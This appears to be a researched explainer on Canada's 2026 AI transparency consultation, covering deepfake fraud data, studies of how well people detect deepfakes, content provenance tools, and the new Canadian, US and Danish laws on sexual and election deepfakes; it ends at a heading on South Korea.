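# Deepfakes and Content Provenance in Canada's 2026 AI Transparency Consultation

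## What did Canada ask about AI-generated content?

From 23 July to 23 September 2026, Canada's federal government held a public consultation on transparency in artificial intelligence (AI). Part of it concerned how people should be able to tell when an AI system has made or altered the text, images, audio or video they come across online. Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, announced the consultation, and the federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), ran it. In its opening news release, the Government of Canada (2026) invited residents, businesses, researchers, civil society organisations and First Nations, Inuit and Métis groups to respond. They could fill in an anonymous survey or email comments.

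ISED's discussion paper *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* (2026) covers five areas: identifying AI-generated content, telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, giving them usable information about AI systems, tracking serious AI incidents, and following the activity of AI agents (systems that take actions, such as purchases, on a user's behalf). The part on AI-generated content includes watermarks, labels and deepfakes.

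### The strategy behind the consultation

The consultation grew out of the national AI strategy, AI for All, which the government launched on 4 June 2026. The strategy's text, ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, commits the government to work on AI transparency, "including capabilities like watermarking of AI-generated content", but does not specify a law or a date. A separate passage promises Canadians legal tools to combat deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that falsely show a person or an event. So the government was already treating disclosure and action against harmful fakes as separate tasks.

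Much of the strategy aims to get Canadians to use AI more. The government wants 60 percent of businesses to have adopted it by 2034, up from 12 percent, and regards low trust as one of the main obstacles. ISED cites a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI systems. When Solomon opened the consultation, he said, "AI adoption moves at the speed of trust." The government hopes that transparency will help build that trust, but it might not, because people who find out how much of a news feed comes from AI may well trust the feed less.

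On the day the strategy was released, University of Ottawa law professor Michael Geist saw it as a decision to put off the hard choices. In *AI for All, Details to Follow* (Geist, 2026), he wrote that the government had no plans for AI-specific regulation and was relying on new privacy rules and a reintroduced online safety law. Seven weeks later, the government listed binding legislation among the ways it could advance AI transparency. This was far from a plan to legislate, but it means the strategy did not settle whether to do so.

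### The terms

AI-generated content means text, images, audio or video that an AI system has produced or substantially altered. "Substantially" is hard to apply to several cases in ISED's discussion paper: a phone applies AI processing to a photograph before saving it, a journalist heavily rewrites an AI first draft, and a musician sings over an AI backing track. ISED concedes that reasonable people may disagree about each case, but anyone who drafts a labelling rule will have to decide whether each one counts.

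Deepfakes are a small part of AI-generated content, and legislators have defined them differently in different statutes. Bill C-34, the online safety bill before Parliament, defines synthetic content as a depiction in sound or image, made by electronic or mechanical means, that people are likely to mistake for an authentic recording. This excludes written text but includes convincing fakes made with ordinary editing software, because the definition does not require the use of AI.

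*Human or AI bot?* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that Minister Solomon's online appeal for public input came with an AI-made video in which Toronto's CN Tower blasts off like a rocket. The video is AI-generated content, but few viewers would take it for footage of a real event, so it is probably not synthetic content in the bill's sense. It would therefore fall under a rule covering all AI-generated content but not under one aimed at deception.

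Provenance is a record of where a piece of content came from and how it has changed since. A company that runs an image generator can add an invisible watermark to its images by slightly shifting some pixel values in a pattern that people do not notice but a matching detector can find. Google's SynthID is one example. The company can also attach provenance metadata, which is information stored with the file but separate from the picture itself, such as a note that an AI tool made the image. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include major technology companies, publishes an open standard for such metadata. A cryptographic signature makes later tampering detectable. Users see the result under the name Content Credentials.

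Now the person posts the picture on a social media site. The site may look for a watermark or metadata, run its own detection software, or ask the person whether AI made it. It can then put a notice next to the picture saying that AI made it. A notice that people can see or hear is called a visible label.

Marking content when it is made and labelling it where people see it are therefore separate steps, usually carried out by different parties. Ordinary viewers can't see a hidden mark, so they learn of it only if somebody runs a detector and reports the result. They can see a label, but a site can only label content it knows is AI-generated. If the generator didn't mark the picture of the burning hillside, the detection software misses it and the uploader doesn't disclose how it was made, the site will show it without a label.

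The remaining terms describe the parties involved. A developer builds AI models or systems. A deployer is an organisation that puts an AI system into a product, service or process it offers or operates, such as a bank that adds a purchased chatbot to its website. A platform is a service where people share and see content. In Canadian bills, the operator is whoever runs the platform. One company can have all of these roles at once. Meta, for example, builds image generators, offers them to the public and runs Facebook and Instagram. ISED points out that because of such overlaps, responsibility for AI rarely falls on a single actor.

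### The four questions

The government asked the public four questions about AI-generated content. The first was whether people would trust what they see online more if they could tell AI work from human work, and for which kinds of content this is most important. ISED's discussion paper gives two views of the purpose: to tell people whenever AI was used to make something, or only to help them spot AI content that misrepresents reality. A product review that its author polished with a chatbot would need a notice on the first view and probably not on the second. The question lists image, video and audio as examples but leaves out text, even though the same paper discusses news reports and reviews. The tools for identifying AI content are also weakest for text, since ISED describes text watermarks as brittle and easy to remove.

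ISED then asked the public what would best help Canadians recognise AI-generated content, suggesting watermarks (visible or invisible), disclaimers and provenance metadata. It acknowledges that people may stop paying attention to labels if they are everywhere, but may assume that unlabelled content is authentic if only some content is labelled. Marks also work best when the content's creator cooperates, and a determined wrongdoer can strip or evade them. ISED therefore says that catching deliberate deception may take different methods from those that support honest disclosure. This concession is important because the paper's case study is about investment scams, and scammers have no reason to cooperate.

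The consultation also asked whether "developers, deployers, or others" should be responsible. It did not name platforms, although respondents could propose them. One likely reason is that Bill C-34 would already place a labelling duty on operators of regulated social media services. The bill would put no such duty on companies that build or offer the generators, so that gap comes up in the consultation.

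Finally, the government asked whether existing market practices, technical tools and laws already make it easy enough to know when content is AI-generated. Respondents who thought not could say where the gaps are and what Ottawa should do about them. The paper names these instruments:

- regulatory measures, including legislation that creates binding duties;
- guidance and voluntary codes of conduct;
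- technical standards and tools, so that a mark made by one company's software is readable by another's;
- research and development;
- literacy initiatives, which teach people to interpret labels and judge content for themselves;
- procurement requirements, under which a company that wants to sell to the government has to meet certain conditions.

ISED expects an effective approach to combine several of these. Procurement rules bind only suppliers who want government business, and a code binds only those who sign it. Legislation can bind companies that would rather not take part, but it is harder to enforce against an anonymous scammer abroad or someone running a freely downloadable model at home.

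Some questions at the end of the paper apply to all five areas. The government asked where action would be premature, how to account for small and medium-sized businesses, how to keep federal measures consistent with provincial and foreign rules, and how to design measures that will still work as the technology changes.

### What the government left open

The discussion paper contains no proposal for a deepfake law and no draft rule on labels or watermarks. ISED writes that the strategy's commitment to work on transparency "does not predetermine the outcomes", and that the consultation will inform, among other things, whether further action is needed at all. The Logic's *Ottawa wants the public’s input on AI transparency rules*, a news item from the week of the launch, also noted that the government was not yet suggesting specific measures.

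In the consultation paper, the government asked who should be responsible for transparency but did not assign that responsibility to anyone. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches public consultations on AI transparency* nevertheless says the paper puts deployers "on the hook" for transparency, making human resources teams that buy AI tools responsible for compliance.

Other legislation bans harmful deepfakes. Parliament had recently passed Bill C-16, which covers non-consensual sexualised deepfakes, and Bill C-25, which covers AI-enabled misinformation in elections. Labels and bans address different problems. A label would identify a sexual deepfake as fake but do very little for the person depicted, who needs the image gone. A fake video of a wildfire does harm mostly because people believe it, so a label that viewers notice and understand could help.

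### The rules already in place

According to ISED, Canada currently has no general requirement for developers or deployers of generative AI systems to disclose AI-generated content. Some narrower duties concern the use of AI rather than its output. Ontario, for example, requires provincially regulated employers to tell job applicants when they use AI to screen, assess or select candidates.

*Saskatchewan introduces bill targeting deceptive AI content* (Kervin, 2026) reported in November that the provincial government had introduced a bill that would require people to disclose AI use in certain circumstances. The province calls it Canada's first legislative framework for deceptive AI. The bill came two months after the federal consultation closed, and it makes the federal question about keeping national and provincial rules consistent somewhat more urgent.

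The nearest thing to a federal disclosure rule is a voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI systems, which the government issued in September 2023. In it, ISED (2023) asks developers of publicly available systems to give people a free and dependable way to check whether content came from those systems. The first priority is sound, images and video, and the Code's example of a method is watermarking. ISED asks managers, the Code's term for organisations that operate a system, to clearly identify as AI any system that people could mistake for a human. It does not ask them to provide a detection method.

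The detection measure is modest even where a company follows it, because it concerns a way to check content rather than a notice that viewers would see. It also covers only the developer's own system, so a person with a suspicious video might have to try several companies' detectors, and negative results from all of them would not prove that the video is real.

The published list of the Code's signatories has 46 names, including Cohere, IBM, Salesforce, TELUS and Resemble AI, which makes voice-generation software. ISED introduces the Code by citing ChatGPT, DALL·E 2 and Midjourney as the systems that had captured the world's attention, but neither OpenAI, which makes the first two, nor Midjourney is on the list. Google and Meta are also missing. A company can mark its output without signing the Code, as Google does with SynthID, so the list is a poor guide to who uses watermarks. But it shows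 how little the government can count on the Code to reach the generators Canadians are likely to encounter.

### Since the consultation closed

ISED promised on the consultation's official page, *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026), to review the submissions and publish a "What We Heard" report. The department also said it might post submissions online and, if there was a lot of feedback, might use AI tools to process it. As of 6 December 2026, searches of English- and French-language news had found no such report or announcement of a next step.

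Some respondents have published their views themselves. For example, Geist's submission is in *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (Geist, 2026), and the Canadian Bar Association's recommendations are in CBA National Magazine's *Advancing AI transparency* (2026).

A wait of this length is not unusual. *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) recounts that the government held a 30-day consultation on the AI strategy in October 2025 and released its report the following February. Officials used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to find common themes in 64,600 answers to 26 questions, which the government said cut many months of work to weeks. A similar interval would put the transparency report in early 2027, but ISED has given no date.

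## What harm have deepfakes done in Canada, and can people spot them?

Most of the harm ISED describes in the discussion paper is fraud. Its case study on deepfakes draws on a KPMG survey of large businesses, the case of an Ottawa couple who lost money in 2023, and the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre, which collects fraud reports nationwide.

In its *Bulletin* (July 2024), the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre warned of a rise in reports of deepfake videos in which politicians, celebrities and news anchors seem to promote investment platforms, merchandise or apps. The bulletin gives no count, so the size of the rise is unclear. In *Watch out for AI-generated government impersonators* (March 2026), the Competition Bureau warned that scammers were using AI to pose as officials, including the prime minister. Both warnings are good evidence that fraudsters use the tactic, but neither includes an estimate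 of the money lost.

The Ottawa case matches a CTV News story about Doug and Victoria Lloyd, a retired couple who lost $177,023 from a line of credit. They saw an online video in which Elon Musk appeared to promote an investment, followed a link in the description and left their phone number. After that, the scammers hardly needed the deepfake. A man claiming to work for a platform called Be the Bank phoned and put them in touch with a "financial advisor", who talked to Doug Lloyd for hours a day, got remote access to the couple's laptop and steered them into cryptocurrency. By late November their account appeared to hold about $500,000, but Lloyd ran into trouble when he tried to withdraw some of it. A label on the video might have discouraged the couple from following the link, but it would not have prevented the phone calls, invented profits or remote access once they had left their number.

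ISED says much less about wildfires, noting only that realistic AI-generated content has appeared during these emergencies, without giving an example or count. A fake picture of a fire could send residents down the wrong road or tie up an emergency line without anyone losing money, so fraud statistics would not include the harm.

### What the KPMG survey measured

KPMG (2026) surveyed owners and senior executives at 251 Canadian companies between 4 and 13 February 2026, through a business panel run by the Angus Reid Group. Every company had annual revenue of at least $50 million, so the results don't apply to small businesses. KPMG reports that 72 percent "say they lost" 1 to 5 percent of their profits to AI-powered fraud over the previous year.

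It is unclear which group the 72 percent is a share of. KPMG attributes another result to "251 Canadian business leaders surveyed by KPMG who experienced fraud", which could mean that all 251 companies were fraud victims. If so, the survey can show how much victims lost but not how common such losses are among large firms.

A survey of this kind can't establish how much money companies lose to AI fraud, only that executives believe they are losing some and which attacks they remember. KPMG reports no check of the answers against company accounts, and an executive who gets a phishing email can't reliably tell whether a chatbot wrote it. KPMG also sells anti-fraud services, which is a reason to want a second source, though it doesn't make the figure wrong.

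The most common attack in the survey was AI-generated phishing emails or chats, at 60 percent. Deepfake documents came next at 39 percent, then calls with a cloned executive's voice at 24 percent. ISED mentions the documents and the calls but leaves out phishing, which makes the survey look more like evidence about deepfakes than it is.

In an earlier KPMG survey, 53 percent of 300 organisations that had suffered fraud lost between one and five percent of their profits to fraud of any kind, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Deepfakes a big worry for Canadian employers*. The two surveys don't show a trend, because KPMG asked a different sample in the newer one, and only about AI-powered fraud.

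### Reported losses, estimates and single cases

The closest thing to a national measure of the harm is the total fraud losses that victims report. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre recorded over 112,000 reports and more than $704 million in losses in 2025 (*Fraud Prevention Month 2026*, 2026). Losses were $578 million in 2023 and $638 million in 2024, according to Vasylchuk (2025) in an article for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Half of the 2025 losses, $351 million from 3,867 victims, came from investment fraud, the type that deepfakes of public figures usually promote.

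Canadians reported losing about $351 million to all types of fraud in the first six months of 2026, according to the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Fraud Trends* (2026), roughly the same pace as in 2025. Investment fraud accounted for $139.6 million, well under half of the total for all of 2025. Losses to spear phishing (messages that impersonate a specific trusted contact) reached $57.7 million, compared with $68 million in all of 2025. A few very large losses can move six-month totals, but these figures don't fit a simple account in which better deepfakes keep increasing investment losses.

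The Centre sorts losses by type of fraud, not by whether a deepfake was used, so none of these figures measures deepfake losses. An investment scam can start with a fake video, a dating app or a cold call. Some news coverage doesn't make this distinction clear. In *Canadians lost $103 million to deepfake crypto scams in 2025*, Moses applies the word "deepfake" to a sum that the Centre reported for crypto investment scams in general.

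Local police have come closer to measuring the harm. While Justin Trudeau was still prime minister, the Edmonton Police Service linked about $1.9 million of that year's $12.8 million in reported investment-scam losses to ads with AI-made images of Trudeau or Elon Musk. Police knew of 15 victims, one of whom had lost nearly $900,000, almost half of the $1.9 million. A national estimate would need this kind of count, but one city's figure for a single scam isn't enough to estimate losses across the country.

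In CP24's *Toronto police warn about rise of scams using AI* (2026), Detective David Coffey, who heads the Toronto police financial crimes unit, says his officers began to feel AI's impact about halfway through 2025. Reports of fraud in the city fell slightly that year, while losses rose 17 percent to $433 million. More convincing scams could explain that, but so could other changes in how fraudsters work. Toronto's losses equal about 60 percent of the Centre's national figure, so many victims probably report to the police but not to the Centre.

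Officials scale up reported losses to account for unreported fraud. The Competition Bureau's *Fraud Prevention Month to bring hidden crime into the spotlight* (2026) says that victims report only 5 to 10 percent of frauds. Based on that range, the Nova Scotia Securities Commission's *Top 3 investment frauds to watch out for 2026* says that investment losses could have reached $5 billion over nine months in which victims reported $275 million. At a 10 percent reporting rate, the total would be $2.75 billion. Both estimates assume that the average loss is the same for reported and unreported frauds. If, as I expect, people report large losses more often than small ones, the true figure would be lower.

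Some Canadians have lost large sums to deepfake scams. A woman from Markham, Ontario, lost $1.7 million after seeing a fake Musk video in July 2023 (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). An 86-year-old Ontario woman lost $900,000 after a deepfake of Prime Minister Mark Carney led her to a fake trading platform, according to the OECD's *AI Deepfake Crypto Scam Defrauds Ontario Senior of $900,000* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database. Such cases make the news because the losses are unusual, so they are a poor guide to the typical loss.

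### Sexual and election deepfakes

Some of the harm can't be measured in money. At a hearing of the Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications (2025), ISED official Samir Chhabra distinguished targeted fraud from deception that affects public trust, democratic institutions or public safety, and from realistic content that uses a person's likeness without consent. He gave no counts for any of them in his opening remarks.

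Sexual deepfakes are a misuse of a person's likeness. ISED lists non-consensual intimate images among the malicious uses of generative AI, but the case study covers only fraud, so readers can't judge from the discussion paper whether this harm is smaller or larger than the fraud. Even a count of reports would miss people who never learn that such an image of them exists and people who are too ashamed to come forward.

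Scammers used deepfakes during the 2025 federal election. The DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025) describes ads on Facebook and X that looked like political content but promoted scams. One group of scammers imitated news sites such as the CBC's and added altered videos in which Carney endorsed fake investment platforms. They were apparently after money, but voters still saw false footage of a party leader. A separate deepfake of Carney reached millions of people, according to the title. That reach doesn't show how many viewers believed the video or changed their vote because of it.

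### Can people tell real from synthetic?

On average, people are little better than guessing at telling deepfakes from real media. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. In the preprint, *As good as chance*, they put average accuracy at 55.5 percent, where guessing would give 50. The confidence interval runs from 48.9 to 62.1 percent, so they could not rule out guessing. Participants did best on audio (62 percent), followed by video (57), images (53) and text (52), but the interval for each also includes 50.

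Diel and colleagues finished searching the literature in October 2024, so their average describes an older generation of fakes. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) reviewed newer research on still pictures of faces in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* They found 56.1 percent accuracy across 36 studies with 13,197 participants and concluded that people do better than chance. Even if they are right, that accuracy is little help to someone deciding whether to trust a picture.

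Experiments with recent video generators give similar results. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed each of 973 American adults 18 silent videos of everyday scenes, half of them real and half made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants classified 62.5 percent correctly, and individual scores ranged from 22 to 100 percent. The researchers collected the answers in November 2025, so even these results are a year old.

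How well people spot a deepfake can depend a lot on how it was made. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked 87 people to judge 36 silent clips, half of them real, and they were right 60 percent of the time. Participants spotted 79 percent of the fakes in which AI had animated a still image, but only 43 percent of those that Veo 3 had made from a written description. The study used only six clips per technique, so a few very convincing ones could account for much of the gap.

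The same participants often distrusted real footage. They correctly identified only 48 percent of genuine environmental scenes and took the rest for AI. These were not disaster videos, but the result is worrying for wildfires, because a resident who dismisses genuine footage of a nearby fire may leave too late. On average, participants erred slightly more towards trust, accepting about 43 percent of AI clips as real and rejecting 36 percent of real ones, although Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that viewers generally lean towards suspecting AI.

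Newer generators don't always produce fakes that are harder to spot. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on face images. Untrained participants who saw one image at a time had an accuracy of about 57 percent when the fakes came from StyleGAN2, a 2020 model, and 75 to 82 percent when they came from OpenAI's image generator in GPT-5, probably because the GPT-5 faces looked too polished. Guo and colleagues did not retouch the images, however, and a scammer can discard any that look wrong.

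They also found that training works best when it matches the generator. A short course on the flaws of GPT-5 images raised accuracy on them from 82 to 94 percent, while a general course left it at about 75 percent. Across the whole experiment, accuracy had not dropped significantly five months later. This is encouraging for literacy programs, but people rarely know which generator made the image they are looking at.

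Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners took a cloned voice for the real person's about 80 percent of the time, and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60 percent of the time. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, which used unfamiliar voices, notes that a clone may be less convincing to someone who knows the speaker well. So an employee who barely knows the chief executive may be easier to fool than the executive's spouse.

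People also can't rely on feeling sure. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) showed 110 people videos with sound from two older deepfake collections. At first viewing, participants were right 63 percent of the time for one collection and 60 percent for the other. The researchers revealed the right answer after every video, then showed the same videos again, and participants still got about a third of them wrong. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 12 percentage points. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants did better, with 76 percent accuracy overall and 72 percent on deepfakes, but they were as confident about the fakes as about the real videos. Xue and colleagues found that people predicted their own scores well on average, but those who were too certain of individual judgments were more willing to share the videos.

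Participants in these experiments knew they were looking for fakes. Someone scrolling through Facebook usually isn't, and would probably do worse. But outside the laboratory, people can also use context. When Doug Lloyd's friends heard about his profits, they told him the scheme was a fraud. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre advises people to assume that any video of a public figure promoting an investment is fake until they have done their own research. That advice works however good the video is, but the Centre's tip to look for unnatural movements or mismatched audio will become less useful as deepfakes improve.

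### Different harms need different remedies

Investment scammers place ads on social media and then move their victims to the phone. The best chances to stop them are when a platform accepts the ad and when a bank sees an unusual transfer. A caller with a cloned voice may reach an employee with no platform in between to attach a label. The employee can hang up and call back on a known number.

The maker of a sexual deepfake may be a classmate or former partner, and the person depicted needs it taken down rather than labelled. The maker of an election deepfake may be a scammer or partisan, and voters may have only days to find out that it is false.

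A label is most likely to help with something like a fake wildfire picture, because the person behind it may just want attention and it spreads in public among people who mostly want the truth.

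## Which deepfakes are already illegal, in Canada and elsewhere?

Two Canadian acts covering deepfakes received royal assent on 18 June 2026, before the consultation opened. The Protecting Victims Act (Bill C-16) covers sexual deepfakes, and the Strong and Free Elections Act (Bill C-25) covers deepfakes of politicians and election officials, but neither requires labelling.

Labelling rules cover a lot of content, most of it harmless, and leave it online with a notice attached. A ban aims to stop people from making or sharing a much narrower range of content, and its wording has to be more exact because people who break it can go to prison. Some legislatures also require platforms to remove a deepfake, whether or not anyone catches the person who posted it.

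### Sexual deepfakes

In 2014 Parliament made it a crime to share an intimate image of someone without their consent, but the definition required a recording of a real person, which an image generator does not make. The offence therefore did not apply to sexual deepfakes, according to the Department of Justice Canada's summary of the reforms, *Protecting Victims Act* (2026). In a guide for victims, refdesk.ca (2026) claims that courts had already extended the offence to sexual deepfakes. The department is the more reliable source, and its account explains why Parliament changed the definition.

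Section 162.1 of the *Criminal Code* now covers a second kind of intimate image: a visual representation, made by any electronic or mechanical means, that shows an identifiable person as nude, nearly nude, exposing their sexual organs or engaged in explicit sexual activity. The image must also be "likely to be mistaken for a visual recording of that person". The section mentions AI software but doesn't require it, so a convincing fake made in Photoshop counts too.

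Prosecutors in a case about a real recording have to show that the person could reasonably expect privacy both when it was made and when the accused shared it. Parliament left that test out for deepfakes. A lawyer's blog, privacylawyer.ca (2026), explains that only a real image comes with the person's expectations about what would happen to it.

The crime is to knowingly publish, distribute, transmit, sell, make available or advertise the image. The accused must also have known that the person depicted did not consent, or been reckless about whether they did. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the accused meant to cause harm, so someone who forwards a deepfake to a group chat as a joke can be guilty. Blackmailers often threaten to share such an image without ever posting anything. That threat is now also a crime if the person making it means to intimidate or be taken seriously.

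The maximum sentence for sharing a sexual deepfake, or threatening to share one, is 10 years in prison. The maximum for real images used to be five years. Prosecutors can also choose a summary trial, the simpler procedure for less serious cases, where the maximum is usually two years less a day. Under the Protecting Victims Act, a judge may also bar someone convicted of sharing such images from using the internet except under conditions the court sets. The new deepfake rules took effect on 18 July 2026.

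An accused person has a defence if sharing the image served the public good and went no further than the public good required. Their motives are irrelevant. Sending the image to the police would probably qualify. A news site that published an uncensored deepfake to illustrate a story about deepfakes would find the defence much harder to establish, because it could report the story without the picture.

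### What the sexual deepfake offence leaves out

The Department of Justice Canada defends the definition as narrow in *Bill C-16* (2026), its statement on how the bill fits the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The department points out that the offence excludes fictitious people and pictures that nobody is likely to take for real. It also argues that a sexual deepfake harms the victim in much the same way as a real intimate image.

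That second argument is in slight tension with the first. At a House of Commons committee hearing published by openparliament.ca, a witness, Ms. Kim, said that people also sexualise someone's images in ways that are not realistic enough to meet the definition. In her view, the harm is the lack of consent. A crude but recognisable cartoon of a student could humiliate her in front of her whole school and still be legal under this section. Parliament had a reason to cover only realistic images, since a ban on unrealistic sexual images would also cover some political cartoons.

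MPs widened the definition in the Act to include people shown as nearly nude, whom the government's February statement did not mention. The courts will have to decide whether a person in a bikini counts. According to the Parliament of Canada's record of Bill C-16 (2025), the House passed the amended bill by 192 votes to 133. The vote is weak evidence of support for the deepfake rules, because the same bill changed the law on murder, mandatory minimum sentences and trial delays.

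The offence also doesn't cover making a deepfake, so someone who produces a realistic nude of an adult colleague and keeps it on their own phone has not broken section 162.1. If the person depicted is under 18, the far stricter law on child sexual abuse material applies, which covers making and possessing images.

Labels could also complicate prosecutions. If someone posts a photorealistic nude of a colleague with the caption "made with AI", viewers may not mistake it for a recording. The test is whether people are likely to mistake "the depiction" for one, which suggests that a judge should look at the picture and ignore the caption. A defence lawyer would argue that the caption counts. If that argument succeeded, a labelling rule could give offenders a defence to criminal charges.

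### Election deepfakes

The older election offence had a similar gap. The 2019 version of the Canada Elections Act prohibited falsely representing oneself as a candidate, party official or election officer with intent to mislead, or causing someone else to do so. BetaKit's *Canada bans “sophisticated deepfakes” of political figures* explains that this did not cover deepfakes because someone who makes a video of a party leader saying something outrageous never claims to be the leader.

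Bill C-25 rewrote section 480.1 of the Canada Elections Act to close this gap. It is now an offence to create, with intent to mislead, an image that people are likely to mistake for one of a protected person, or an imitation of that person's voice that they are likely to mistake for the real one. The section also covers audio recordings that falsely represent what the person said, which could include a genuine speech with a few words cut out. Distributing any of this is also an offence if done with intent to mislead, which a voter who shares a fake believing it is real does not have.

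The protected people include party leaders, candidates, people seeking a nomination or the leadership of a party, election officers, and the Chief Electoral Officer and their staff. Journalists, ordinary voters and celebrities who endorse candidates are not on the list.

Making a deceptive deepfake of a candidate is a crime even before anyone has seen it, but making a sexual deepfake of an adult and keeping it private is not. The candidate offence requires intent to mislead, which explains some of the difference. Still, the sexual deepfake may well do more harm to the person depicted if other people see it.

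The section's wording also extends beyond elections. Prosecutors don't have to show that the accused wanted to affect a vote, and the section isn't limited to campaign periods. Read literally, it covers an advertisement in which a fake Mark Carney promotes an investment platform, because Carney leads a registered party and the scammer means to mislead, but not the same advertisement with a fake Elon Musk. A judge might read the section more narrowly to fit the Act's purpose, and the offence is too new for there to be much guidance.

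Another new offence covers knowingly making or publishing false statements about the election itself to disrupt it or change its result. This includes false statements about who may vote, where and when to vote, or how officials count the ballots. A fake video of a closed polling station could fall under this offence even if no politician appears in it.

People convicted of the deepfake offence face up to five years in prison, a $50,000 fine or both. In a summary trial, the maximum is one year and $20,000. The Government of Canada's backgrounder *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026) also describes a large increase in administrative penalties, to a maximum of $25,000 for an individual and $100,000 for an organisation. The Commissioner of Canada Elections, who enforces the Act, can impose these without a criminal trial. But the list of violations in the text that received royal assent does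 not include section 480.1, so the Commissioner can't use this quicker route for a deepfake and needs a prosecution, which has a higher standard of proof.

Amendments to election law normally don't apply to an election called within six months of their passage. Parliament exempted many of the changes in the Strong and Free Elections Act, including this ban, so the ban would have covered even a snap election in the summer of 2026.

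### Fraud, privacy and provincial law

Investment scams were illegal long before deepfakes. The general fraud offence in the *Criminal Code* covers anyone who uses deceit to take people's money, and carries a maximum of 14 years in prison when the amount is over $5,000. Defrauding the Lloyds was therefore a crime even without a special deepfake law, and the problem in such cases is finding the scammers.

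Privacy law mostly governs organisations. ISED's discussion paper lists the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, which sets rules for how businesses collect, use and disclose personal information. The Act could matter for a company that sells a "nudify" app, which turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes. It does not apply to individuals who use information only for personal purposes, so it is little help against an ex-partner who uses the app.

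Unpublished's *As feds look to criminalize deepfakes, advocates want a way to erase* (2026) reports that several provinces have extended their intimate-image laws to pictures created or altered with AI, so victims can sue the people who share them instead of waiting for the police. The details vary, so a victim's options depend partly on where they live.

British Columbia's Intimate Images Protection Act goes further than most such laws. It covers altered images even if they aren't realistic, and victims can ask the province's online Civil Resolution Tribunal to order a person or website to delete an image. In September 2025 the tribunal ordered the social media company X to pay $100,000 for failing to comply with such an order, because X had blocked the image only for users in Canada. The case shows that a province can make demands of a foreign platform, but that removing even one image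 can take a lot of effort.

Under section 164.1 of the federal *Criminal Code*, a judge can also order the deletion of an intimate image from a computer system, but only if the system is within the court's jurisdiction, and much of what Canadians see is on servers in other countries.

### A fake video of a teacher

Suppose a parent with a grudge makes a realistic fake video of a teacher shouting racist abuse at a pupil and posts it to a neighbourhood Facebook group. The video isn't sexual, the teacher isn't running for office, and nobody is asking for money. Neither of the 2026 offences applies, because Parliament has so far addressed only sexual and electoral misuse of a person's likeness.

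The teacher could sue for defamation if they can find out who posted the video and afford a lawyer. An older offence in section 372 of the *Criminal Code* might also apply. It covers sending information one knows to be false with intent to injure or alarm someone. A fake wildfire video might fall under it too, if the person behind it meant to frighten people. But someone who posts a fake fire to gain followers may not intend to alarm anyone in particular, and police rarely have much time for disputes in Facebook groups.

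The teacher most needs Facebook to take the video down that afternoon, but no general federal law requires it to. The same is true for adults shown in sexual deepfakes. The April article in Unpublished quotes Abel, an advocate who thought criminal penalties alone were too slow: "We need something more immediate like our U.S. counterpart." Two bills before Parliament, C-34 and C-277, would put duties on platforms, but neither was law when C-16 and C-25 passed.

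### The United States: removal within 48 hours

The American law Abel had in mind is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Donald Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It covers intimate images published without consent, both real ones and what Congress calls "digital forgeries". An image counts as a forgery only if a reasonable person could not distinguish it from an authentic picture of the individual.

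Congress made it a federal crime to knowingly publish such a forgery. When the person depicted is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a minor. Both are much shorter than the Canadian maximum, and the offence is harder to prove than Canada's.

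The removal duty took effect a year later, on 19 May 2026. A platform that hosts users' content must give victims a way to report intimate images. Once it receives a valid request, it has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The victim signs the request, identifies the image and states in good faith that they did not consent to its publication. They don't need a court order or the name of the person who posted the image. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can take action against platforms that don't comply.

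Congress gave platforms little reason to refuse a doubtful removal request, because they risk a penalty for ignoring a valid request but are not liable for removing a lawful picture in good faith. Unlike US copyright law, the Act also gives uploaders no formal process for contesting a removal. Before it passed, civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that people would use removal requests to get rid of lawful material they disliked. That worry is reasonable, but for most nude pictures, a wrongful removal does little harm compared with leaving a real victim's image up for weeks.

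### Denmark: a right over one's own likeness

In June 2025 the Danish government announced, with support from most parties in parliament, that it would amend copyright law to give people a right over realistic digital imitations of their appearance and voice. Under the proposal, people who found such imitations of themselves online could demand their removal and seek compensation. The culture minister, Jakob Engel-Schmidt, said that platforms that did not comply could face heavy fines.

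This would solve the teacher's problem, because they would only have to show that somebody had published a realistic imitation of them without permission. They would not have to show that the video was sexual, that it concerned an election or even that it damaged their reputation.

The drawback is a much wider rule, which would apply to harmless imitations as well as cruel ones unless an exception covered them. The government proposed exceptions for parody and satire, but a documentary that recreates a politician's private meeting is neither. The proposed right would also last for 50 years after a person's death, so heirs could object to how a filmmaker portrays someone long dead.

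The government planned for the law to start on 31 March 2026. These terms come from its 2025 proposal, so anyone who wants to rely on the right would need to check whether parliament has enacted it and in what form.

### South Korea: no campaign deepfakes for 90 days

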